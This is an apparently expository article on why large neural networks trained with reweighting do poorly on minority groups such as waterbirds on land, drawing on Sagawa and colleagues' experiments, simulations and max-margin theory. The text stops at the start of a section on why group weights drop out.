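# Memorization of minority-group examples as an explanation of poor worst-group accuracy in large neural networks

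## What are spurious correlations, minority groups and worst-group accuracy?

An image classifier can correctly label every training picture of a waterbird on land and still get many new ones wrong. For example, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The network reached 100% accuracy on those pictures and 97.3% on new ones, but only 60.0% on new pictures from the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

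Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation a year later in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A large network can fit most of the training pictures from the background alone and memorize the few exceptions individually. It then reaches zero training error without having to use the features that make a bird a waterbird.

### Groups and worst-group error

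Each example in such a problem has an input $x$ (the picture), a label $y$ (the class the model should predict) and a spurious attribute $a$, which goes with the label in most training examples but does not define it. Here the label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is a water or land background. The correlation between the two is real in the training data, so a model that uses it will mostly be right on new data with the same proportions. It is spurious because the correct label does not depend on the background, so a duck in a forest is still a waterbird.

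Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, one for each pair $g = (y, a)$. The majority groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, where the background matches the label. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

Attributes are facts about an example, while features are parts of the input from which a model could infer those facts. A core feature reflects the label itself, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature reflects the spurious attribute, such as the waves or tree trunks behind the bird. Every picture contains both, and a classifier can use either or both. Spurious correlations also occur in text. In the MultiNLI dataset, a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, and Sagawa and colleagues noted in 2019 that negation words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction. Like a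 waterbird on land, a contradiction without a negation word doesn't fit the usual correlation.

To score a model $w$, both papers look at the group where it does worst. The worst-group error is

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\left[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\right],$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and the 0-1 loss $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expectation inside the maximum is therefore just the share of examples in group $g$ that the model gets wrong. Worst-group accuracy is one minus this error.

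### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence on real images comes from two datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built the first, Waterbirds, for their 2019 paper. They took photographs from CUB, a collection of bird pictures labeled with each bird's species and outline. They counted seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

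The 95% match between bird and background holds only in the training set. In the validation and test sets, half of the birds of each type appear on water and half on land. Without this balancing, the rare groups would have had too few test pictures for a reliable estimate of accuracy. The researchers therefore had to weight the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set to calculate average accuracies such as the 97.3% above. The 2019 paper also notes that balancing the validation set makes tuning easier than it would be in practice, where the validation data would normally be as skewed as the training data.

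CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces with annotated attributes. The task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Because the images are ordinary photographs rather than composites, the group sizes in both the training and test sets reflect how often each combination of hair color and gender occurs in the collection.

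| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
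| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The counts come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the training counts add up to the totals in the 2019 paper, 4,795 and 162,770. Versions of Waterbirds differ slightly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, with the same total, so twelve pictures seem to have changed groups.

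The table shows why average accuracy is a poor guide here. A classifier that used only the background would get every majority example in Waterbirds right and every minority example wrong. Its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, would be 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Models can rely on the spurious feature to different degrees. The ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, so it must have made some use of the birds themselves.

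CelebA doesn't divide neatly into majority and minority groups. Blond hair is correlated with being a woman, since 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. But if the majority consists of blond women and non-blond men, the groups where attribute and label agree, then non-blond women belong to the minority even though they are the largest group. Non-blond people are split almost evenly between the sexes, and blond men are the only rare group.

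Blond men are also rare in CelebA's test set, which has only 180 of them, and this limits how precisely worst-group accuracy can be measured. In a 2019 comparison of tuned models, Sagawa and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points for the worst-group accuracy of a conventionally trained network on CelebA, compared with 1.9 points on Waterbirds. A difference of two or three points between methods on CelebA is therefore weak evidence on its own that one method is better.

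### Two training objectives

The conventional way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means minimizing the average loss over the training examples:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y,g)}\left[\ell(w;(x,y))\right].$$

The hat on the expectation marks an average over the training set. The loss $\ell$ is usually a smooth stand-in for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss, because gradient-based training requires a loss that changes gradually with the model's weights. Under ERM, each group's weight in the average is proportional to its size, so the 56 waterbirds on land contribute only a little over 1% of the terms.

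Reweighting is the obvious remedy. It divides each example's loss by $\hat{p}_g$, the fraction of training examples that belong to its group:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y,g)}\left[\frac{1}{\hat{p}_g}\,\ell(w;(x,y))\right].$$

If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ examples, then $\hat{p}_g = n_g/n$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $n$ and leaves the sum of the four groups' average losses, so each group counts equally regardless of its size. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then carries about as much weight as 62 landbirds on land. The method requires each example's group label during training but not afterwards.

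Reweighting changes which errors a model makes when it cannot fit every training example. If a small model relied on the background, its errors on the two minority groups would greatly increase the reweighted loss. But if a model can fit every example with a loss close to zero, it is close to the minimum of both the original and reweighted objectives, and the weights hardly distinguish it from any other model that fits the data as well.

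### Models that fit every training example

An interpolating model classifies every training example correctly, and an overparameterized model is larger than it needs to be to do so. Classical statistics gives reason to distrust both, because it predicts that a growing model will first capture more of the real structure in the data and then begin to fit chance patterns in the training sample. Its error on new data should therefore fall and then rise in a U shape.

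Large neural networks often behave differently. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit all of its training data. In one experiment, they trained a simple two-layer network on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, keeping the first layer at random values and fitting only the output weights. Test error followed the familiar U-shaped curve and peaked at 10,000 random features, one for each training picture, where the model was useless as a classifier. As they added more features, the error fell again, to below the lowest value that any of the smaller models had reached. This second fall gives the pattern its name, double descent.

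A bigger model can do better than a smaller one even when both fit the training data perfectly. At the threshold, the model has just enough parameters to pass through every training point, so there is hardly any choice of fit and the result is usually erratic. Beyond the threshold, many different fits reach zero training error, and the result depends on which one training finds. Belkin and colleagues always took the fit with the smallest weights, as measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). With more features available, that norm shrinks and the fit gets smoother. In their example of a curve through ten points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the norm, suitably scaled, from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly less jagged.

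In linear least-squares regression, one of the simplest cases, gradient descent that starts near zero converges to the smallest-norm solution without any explicit constraint on the norm, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The explanation for deep networks is less precise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that as the number of parameters grows, simple solutions make up a larger share of all the solutions that fit the data, so training is more likely to find one.

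That explanation is probably incomplete. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, still describe the cause of double descent as not well understood in full generality. They trained image networks of increasing width on data in which 20% of the labels were random. Single networks showed the usual peak in test loss near the threshold, but the peak largely disappeared when they averaged the predictions of eight networks trained by a method that approximates Bayesian sampling. Some of the extra test loss at the threshold therefore seems to come from relying on a single trained network.

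These results concern average error and guarantee nothing for any particular group. The smallest-norm or simplest fit may work very well on the pictures that make up 95% of the data and badly on the rest. The explanation that Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020 depends on this possibility. Many fits have zero training error, but some use the bird and others the background, and training may favour those that use the background. They tested this explanation by making models larger and tracking error on the worst group separately from average error.

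In those experiments, the groups with the highest test error were the smallest ones, waterbirds on land and blond men, even though the large models made no errors on the training examples of either group. The researchers called this "memorizing" the minority examples. Informally, a model memorizes an example when it gets it right in training by using patterns that do not carry over to new examples of the same kind. So far the word describes little more than a gap between two accuracies, such as the 99.9% in training and 41.1% in testing that the 2019 paper reported for the worst group of CelebA. The gap does not show which details of a picture the network used, or whether fitting those details causes the errors or merely accompanies them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), however, attributes the gap to memorization by a small portion of a network's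 neurons.

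## What happened to the worst group when models were made larger?

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that networks able to fit all their training data did badly on the worst group, even when training concentrated on that group. The same training method worked much better with strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting the data so closely. A small network can't fit the data so closely either, so the 2020 experiments followed up this result by changing the size of the model while keeping the training objective the same.

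### Two ways to vary model size

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10 networks, which are shallower than ResNet-50, with widths from 1 to 96. A wider network has more channels in each layer, so it can detect more patterns. Each network trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Worst-group error fluctuated between epochs, so the researchers averaged it over the last ten.

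On Waterbirds they trained only a classifier. They first passed each picture through a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and whose weights they kept frozen. This turned the picture into a list of numbers $x$. From that list they computed $m$ random features,

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) \in \mathbb{R}^m,$$

where each row of the matrix $W$ is a random direction and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Finally they fitted an essentially unregularized logistic regression, a linear classifier, to $\phi(x)$. Training adjusts only the $m$ weights of this classifier, so $m$ is the size of the model. It ran from 1 to 10,000, which is more than twice the number of training pictures.

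The CelebA networks are closer to normal practice, but a wider network may also learn different features, which makes it harder to say why its errors change. The Waterbirds models all use the same frozen ResNet-18 features, so if a larger model does worse on waterbirds on land, the difference must lie in how the classifier uses those features.

Both sets of models used the reweighted objective.

On CelebA, the smallest network, with width 1, had the lowest worst-group test error, at 25.6%. Its worst-group training error was 12.4%. As width increased, training error went to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the model with the lowest worst-group test error had 90 random features, with a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Among the models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. Average test error fell as models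 grew on both datasets.

These differences are too large to be sampling noise. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an error rate of 60% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, but the gap is about 35 points. The Waterbirds comparison is also fair to the large models, since it is between the best small model and the best interpolating one.

The worst group may differ between model sizes, but this doesn't weaken the comparison, because worst-group error is the highest error on any group. The width-1 network's worst-group error was 25.6%, so its error on blond men was at most 25.6%. The wide networks did worse than guessing on blond men, getting most of them wrong.

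### From error rates to memorization

Sagawa and colleagues based their conclusion about memorization on comparing the large and small models. The small models, trained on the same pictures with the same objective, got roughly three quarters of the worst group right in testing, so the data must contain a pattern that works reasonably well for all four groups, and training can find it. This is evidence against two other explanations for why the large models failed on groups they had fitted perfectly in training: that the minority groups are hard, and that 56 waterbirds on land are too few to learn from.

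A large model should be able to use that pattern too. If the 10,000 random features include the 90 that worked best, the large classifier could copy the small one by giving the other 9,910 features zero weight. It could then use some of those features to fit the training pictures that the small model got wrong, and reach zero training error while keeping most of the useful pattern. The failure must therefore come from which solution training tends to reach, which machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias, and not from a lack of capacity. The 2020 paper also studied the source of this bias in a simulation and a simplified linear model.

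The argument is convincing about the choice of solution but weaker on memorization. The experiments varied model size and measured error, but they did not measure how much the fit to any one picture depended on having that picture in the training set. A gap between training and test error could also arise from a pattern that several minority training pictures share by chance, such as a certain kind of forest behind a certain kind of gull. Such a pattern would fail on new pictures even though it is not specific to a single example.

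The experiments also leave open how far the large models ignored the core features. Group-by-group errors for the ResNet-50 from 2019, which Sagawa and colleagues showed in their slides for the 2020 paper, suggest that it used both kinds of feature:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 40% |
| Landbirds | 21% | 0.4% |

The network's error rate was eight times as high for waterbirds on land as for waterbirds on water, and about fifty times as high for landbirds on water as for landbirds on land. The background had a large effect, but the network still classified most waterbirds on land correctly.

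Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, gave stronger evidence that large networks retain information about the core features. They corrected networks after training them with ERM. One correction retrained only the last layer, for example on data with equal group sizes. The other left the weights unchanged and adjusted the score threshold for choosing between labels, setting it separately for each value of the spurious attribute. They found both corrections competitive with methods that change the training itself, and with them larger models could do better on the worst group.

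The threshold result is hard to explain if a network responds only to the background. Such a network would give waterbirds and landbirds on land backgrounds much the same scores, so no threshold could separate them. "Uses the background and memorizes the exceptions" therefore leaves out what a large network has learned about the birds themselves, though it may still describe how the uncorrected network arrives at many of its answers.

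### The same models without reweighting

In a control experiment in the appendix of their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues repeated both experiments with ERM and found poor worst-group error across model sizes. This considerably narrows the claim the paper is often remembered for, that larger models are worse for minority groups.

| Dataset | Training objective | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, interpolating models |
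|---|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | Reweighting | 25.6% | above 60% |
| CelebA | ERM | above 50% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Waterbirds | ERM | about 44% | about 44% |

The best ERM models had low average test error, at 4.6% on CelebA (width 96) and 4.2% on Waterbirds (6,000 random features).

The only good worst-group results in the table come from small models trained with reweighting. The worst group did not do well under ERM at any model size. Reweighting helped the small models, but most or all of that benefit disappeared in the large ones. The size experiments do not explain why upweighting the minority stops working as models get larger.

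Omitting the training objective makes later results look more contradictory than they are. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger models did no worse on the worst group under ERM, which agrees with the 2020 control. In the introduction to *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) present this finding alongside the 2020 result but do not mention that larger models did worse in the 2020 study under reweighting.

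### Why small models also fail under ERM

A small model can't fit every training example, so the mistakes it makes depend on how heavily the objective penalizes each one. For example, one hypothetical Waterbirds classifier might use only the background and get every minority picture wrong, while another might use the bird and get 15% of each group wrong.

ERM averages error over all pictures, so it favors the background classifier, with 5% error, over the bird classifier, with 15%. Reweighting averages over the four groups instead. This raises the background classifier's error to 50%, because it fails completely on two of the four groups, while the bird classifier's error stays at 15%. Real training minimizes a smooth loss rather than a count of mistakes, but the same trade-off applies, so a model with limited capacity can reach a lower average loss under ERM by using the background.

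The same thing happens on real pictures when regularization keeps a network from fitting all its training data. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds using ERM with a strong penalty on large weights. It classified 97.6% of the training pictures correctly, but only 35.7% of those in the worst group (20 of the 56 waterbirds on land). When they stopped training early instead, the network classified 7.1% of the worst group's training pictures correctly (4 of the 56). Accuracy on new pictures from the worst group was 21.3% with the penalty and 6.7% with early stopping, while average test accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases.

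These networks got most of the minority training pictures wrong, so they had not memorized the minority, and they did badly on new minority pictures for the same reason. Reliance on the spurious feature is therefore enough to cause poor worst-group accuracy without memorization. In a large model, memorization would matter less directly, by removing the training errors on the minority that reweighting was supposed to amplify.

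### Why the weights lose their effect

The logistic loss shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the margin of a training example, meaning the model's score for it, counted as positive when the predicted label is correct. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is close to $e^{-t}$ once $t$ is fairly large. Reweighting makes one waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as one landbird on land, and

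$$62\,e^{-t} = e^{-(t-\log 62)} \approx e^{-(t-4.1)}.$$

Multiplying the loss by 62 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by about 4.1. A change of that size matters a lot while many margins are near zero or negative. But a model that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its weights, which also scales up all the margins. When typical margins reach the hundreds, a shift of 4.1 barely moves the boundary between the two labels.

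In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already observed the effect of weighting fade in practice. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 training pictures of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test pictures that an unregularized network classified as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. Removing examples from one class, however, had a lasting effect.

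Their experiments weighted whole classes rather than groups within a class, and the effect of the weights did not always fade. A ResNet with batch normalization, a standard step that rescales the signals between layers, was still affected by the weights after 1,000 epochs. The CelebA networks of 2020 also used batch normalization and trained for only 50 epochs, so reweighting may have kept some influence on them, though evidently not enough to prevent poor accuracy on blond men.

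The 2019 results on Waterbirds also suggest that the training objective can matter even when a network fits every training example. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With ordinary regularization, both methods reached 100% training accuracy on every group, but worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% with the robust method and 60.0% with ERM. On CelebA it was 41.1% with both. Zero training error can therefore reduce or remove the objective's influence, but how much depends on the model and on how training proceeds.

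### The effect of strong regularization

If upweighting fails because large models fit every training example, preventing them from doing so should help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with a strong L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights times a constant, such as 0.05, to the loss.

With a strong regularization penalty, the large reweighted models no longer reached zero training error. Their worst-group test error fell well below that of their weakly regularized counterparts, though their average error rose somewhat. The penalty had little effect on small models. A small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, but larger models now seemed to do better on Waterbirds. Under ERM, worst-group error stayed high even with the strong penalty, because the objective still gave the minority very little weight.

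## When does a large model choose the spurious feature in a simulation?

Waterbirds on land may differ from other waterbirds in more than their background. For example, the 56 training pictures could show unusual species, or birds that are hard to make out against a forest, so a high error on that group has several possible causes. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) avoided this ambiguity by generating artificial data in which they controlled every difference between the groups.

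### The artificial data

Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both equal to 1 or −1. Its input consists of 200 numbers. The first 100 are core features and the other 100 are spurious features, drawn from normal distributions:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I_{100}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I_{100}).$$

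Every core feature has mean $y$ and every spurious feature has mean $a$, with independent noise in each. The noise variance is 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious ones, so the spurious-core information ratio, which is the first variance divided by the second, is 100.

A single core feature is a very weak predictor of the label, because its mean is 1 or −1 and its standard deviation is 10. The average of all 100 core features is more useful because its standard deviation is 1, but it still has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples. The average of the spurious features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it predicts the attribute with almost no error.

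The training set has 3,000 examples and a majority fraction of 0.9, so the attribute agrees with the label in 2,700 examples and disagrees in the other 300. The classifier is an unregularized logistic regression on random ReLU features, as in the Waterbirds experiment. The reweighted training objective counts each minority example nine times as much as a majority example. With 10,000 random features, the classifier can fit all 3,000 examples.

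In this data, the groups differ only in the signs of $y$ and $a$, whereas groups of photographs can also differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong. The simulation also gives both kinds of feature the same form, so only the two noise variances determine how hard it is to infer the label compared with the attribute. This rules out an explanation that could apply to photographs, where a bird's shape may be a more complicated pattern than a lake's color and a network might rely on the background simply because it is easier to compute.

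The lowest possible worst-group error in the simulation is 16%, which a classifier achieves by averaging the core features. No classifier can do better because the spurious attribute carries no information about the label when all four groups count equally.

### Large models with and without the spurious signal

The simulation reproduced the pattern from the two image datasets. Worst-group test error was lowest, at 28.5%, in a model too small to fit all the training data. As the number of random features increased, worst-group error rose and leveled off at around 55%, while average test error fell. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), a mathematical analysis of regression with random projections, likewise finds that differences in test error between groups can persist however many parameters a model has.

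Sagawa and colleagues examined two of the models more closely. The model with 80 random features had low training and test error in every group. The one with 10,000 had zero training error and very low error on new majority examples, but high error on new minority examples. Since the groups differ only in whether the two signs agree, the large model must have been using the spurious features.

The large model must have made some use of the core features, as the ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds, even though its minority error of 55% was close to what guessing would give. A classifier that used only the attribute would give the same answer for majority and minority examples with the same attribute. That answer would be right for one group and wrong for the other, so the two error rates would add up to 100%. A minority error of 55% would then imply a majority error of 45%, but the large model's majority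 error was far lower.

As a control, Sagawa and colleagues set the mean of the spurious features to zero, which turned them into pure noise. With this change, an overparameterized model achieved the lowest worst-group error. The core features were as noisy as before, so a large model still had to memorize the training examples that could not be classified correctly from those features, but this did no net harm. In this simulation, then, fitting every example hurts the worst group only when the model can also use a spurious signal.

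### The majority fraction

The researchers next varied the majority fraction (0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99) while keeping the total at 3,000 examples. With balanced groups, the large models had a lower worst-group error than any of the small ones. Raising the majority fraction reversed this, and the higher the fraction, the more a larger model increased worst-group error.

Balancing the groups adds minority examples and also removes the spurious correlation, because the attribute then matches the label only half the time. At a majority fraction of 0.99, the attribute matches the label in 2,970 of the 3,000 training examples and differs from it in the other 30.

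Small models also did worse as the majority fraction rose. Reweighting gives the minority half of the total weight but doesn't add information about it. At a majority fraction of 0.99, half of the objective depends on 30 examples, including their noise. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) describe how giving more weight to a scarce group removes the bias from an estimate of the loss but can greatly increase its variance. If losses vary equally within each group, the reweighted average over 3,000 examples is only as precise as an ordinary average over 1,080 examples at a majority fraction of 0.9, and over about 119 at 0.99.

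### The spurious-core information ratio

Sagawa and colleagues tested three ratios of core to spurious noise variance (0.1, 1 and 100) by changing the spurious variance and keeping the core variance at 100. The cleaner the spurious features were relative to the core features, the more the large models relied on them and the more increasing model size lowered worst-group accuracy. Small models did better than large ones on the worst group only when the ratio was about 1 or more. Because only three ratios were tested, the exact ratio at which large models start to do worse is unknown.

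The ratio had little effect on the small models. Under reweighting, they have to rely mainly on the core features, which don't change when the spurious features become less noisy. Raising the majority fraction, however, removes minority examples that a model of any size needs.

Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when both the majority fraction and the ratio were high enough. In every case, average test error fell as model size increased.

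Even at a ratio of 1, where the spurious features are no cleaner than the core features, they can reduce worst-group accuracy. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, describe the condition for this harm as a spurious signal comparable in strength to the core signal. They studied linear classifiers on similar Gaussian data and proved that large ones can still achieve low worst-group error, even with extreme imbalance, if the loss function requires larger margins for minority examples. A model can therefore fit every training example without having poor worst-group accuracy. Their guarantee requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one, so it would not cover the baseline simulation, where the spurious signal is far stronger.

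### The solution with the least to memorize

Sagawa and colleagues proposed that, among solutions with zero training error, training favors those that memorize the fewest examples. Training would therefore lead a large model to the rule with the fewest exceptions.

If 90 of 100 bird pictures have a background that matches the label, a model that relies on the background has to memorize the other 10. If the bird's shape suggests the wrong label in 16 of the pictures, perhaps because some birds are partly hidden, a model that relies on shape has to memorize those 16. Such examples, which Sagawa and colleagues call outliers in their slides, occur in every group. If shape misleads equally often in each group, about 14 of the 16 belong to the majority and about two to the minority.

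The background rule leaves less to memorize, so the hypothesis predicts that a large model will use it. On new pictures, the background rule misclassifies the whole minority, while the shape rule misclassifies about 16% of each group.

Changing the numbers can reverse the prediction. If only 50 of the 100 backgrounds matched the label, the background rule would leave 50 exceptions, while the shape rule would still leave 16. Clearer pictures would have a similar effect, because if shape misled in only five of the original 100, the shape rule would leave five examples to memorize, compared with 10 for the background rule.

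Each memorized example adds the same amount to this count, whether or not it comes from the minority, which fits the finding that upweighting the minority helps small models much more than large ones.

In the baseline simulation, a rule that uses only the spurious features leaves 300 training examples to memorize, while one that uses only the core features leaves about 476, or 16% of 3,000. Comparing these counts correctly predicts that large models will rely more on the spurious features, but it doesn't predict that they will still use some of the core signal.

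Allowing a mixture of the two features accounts for this. Suppose a classifier adds the average core feature to $\beta$ times the average spurious feature and predicts the sign of the sum. If we ignore the tiny amount of noise left in the spurious average, the mixture with the fewest expected mistakes on the training data has

$$\beta = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_{\text{maj}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}},$$

where $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the majority fraction. In the baseline, $\beta$ is about 1.1, and the mixture leaves only about 210 examples to memorize, 162 from the minority and 48 from the majority. It would get 54% of new minority examples wrong, which is remarkably close to the 55% at which the large models leveled off.

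| Majority fraction | To memorize, spurious features only | To memorize, core features only | Minority error of the best mixture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 476 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 476 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 476 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 30 | 476 | 90% |

The close match between the calculation and the simulation is probably partly luck. The calculation assumes that the classifier uses the true averages, while a trained model estimates its weights from noisy examples, and the details it memorizes add further noise to its predictions on new examples. But in both the calculation and the simulation, the error rises with the majority fraction.

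Mixtures also help to explain the harm at a ratio of 1, where using the spurious features can reduce the amount to memorize even though the core features are better on their own. A rule that used only the spurious features would leave about 681 examples to memorize, compared with 476 for the core features. Giving the two averages equal weight reduces the number to about 362, because the two signals point to the same label in most training examples and their noise partly cancels out. But this mixture would get half of all new minority examples wrong.

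Memorization also requires details that distinguish one training example from another, which the noise in the 200 inputs provides here. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) adapted this setup without such noise in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, and their model ended up using the core feature.

As in the image experiments, Sagawa and colleagues inferred memorization from error rates alone, so the simulation supports the hypothesis only indirectly. It also doesn't explain why the number of exceptions should affect training. The logistic loss contains no term for that number, and a model that memorizes 476 examples can fit the training data as well as one that memorizes 300. The researchers argued that memorizing more examples requires larger weights, and they proved a version of this for a simpler linear model.

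## Why would training prefer to memorize the minority?

To make the link between memorization and large weights exact, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the random features in their simulation with a linear model simple enough for a proof. In this model, memorizing an example has a precise definition and requires larger weights.

### One core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features

In the linear model, the input of each example has three parts, $x = [x_{\text{core}}, x_{\text{spu}}, x_{\text{noise}}]$, with

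$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right).$$

The core feature and the spurious feature are now single numbers, which correspond to the two averages in the simulation. A variance of 100 in each of the simulation's 100 core features therefore corresponds to a core variance of 1 here. The $N$ noise features carry no information about the label or the attribute, and their total variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ does not depend on $N$.

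Noise features make memorization possible because random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. The dot product of two examples' noise vectors is typically about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$, while the dot product of a noise vector with itself is about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes that example's score but barely affects the scores of all other examples, whether training or unseen.

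The classifier has one weight per feature, $w = [w_{\text{core}}, w_{\text{spu}}, w_{\text{noise}}]$, and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. The number of noise features, $N$, therefore determines the size of the model. With $N = 0$, the model has two weights and will make mistakes on noisy data, but it can fit any set of labels when $N$ is far above the number of training examples.

Sagawa and colleagues checked that this model behaves like their simulation. When the variances matched, the two had similar worst-group errors once they were overparameterized. Very small models behaved differently, because a few random features summarize 200 inputs poorly, whereas the linear model can always use $x_{\text{core}}$ directly.

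### The classifier that training approaches

When some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up those weights always lowers it further. But the trained model's predictions depend only on the direction in which its weight vector ends up pointing.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linear classifiers it ends up at the maximum-margin classifier,

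$$\hat{w}^{\text{mm}} = \underset{\|w\|_2 = 1}{\arg\max}\; \min_i\; y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)}).$$

At large margins, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is its margin. If one example has a margin of 10 and another has a margin of 12, the first contributes about 7 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first contributes about 55 times as much. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient, and gradient descent keeps turning the boundary away from them.

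The same classifier has another description that is more useful here. If a weight vector of length 1 has a smallest margin of $m$, dividing it by $m$ raises the smallest margin to 1 and changes the length to $1/m$. The largest possible $m$ therefore gives the shortest possible vector:

$$\hat{w}^{\text{minnorm}} = \underset{w}{\arg\min}\; \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)}) \geq 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

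Sagawa and colleagues call any $w$ that satisfies these constraints a separator. Gradient descent tends towards the separator with the smallest norm, even though the training objective has no term for the norm or the margin.

The distance to the limiting direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but the norm of its last layer grew only from 20.3 to 27.5. A network trained for only 50 epochs may therefore be far from its limit.

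The classifier that training converges to also depends on the training algorithm. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues, the optimizer Adam reached zero training error but did not converge to the maximum-margin classifier, while gradient descent with momentum did. This is relevant to the CelebA networks of 2020, which were trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

The theory is less complete for deep networks. *Position* (2026) describes an extension to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. It also cites experiments on small image networks in which the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after training error had reached zero. But Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions, and their theorem doesn't determine which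 one training finds.

### Why the group weights drop out

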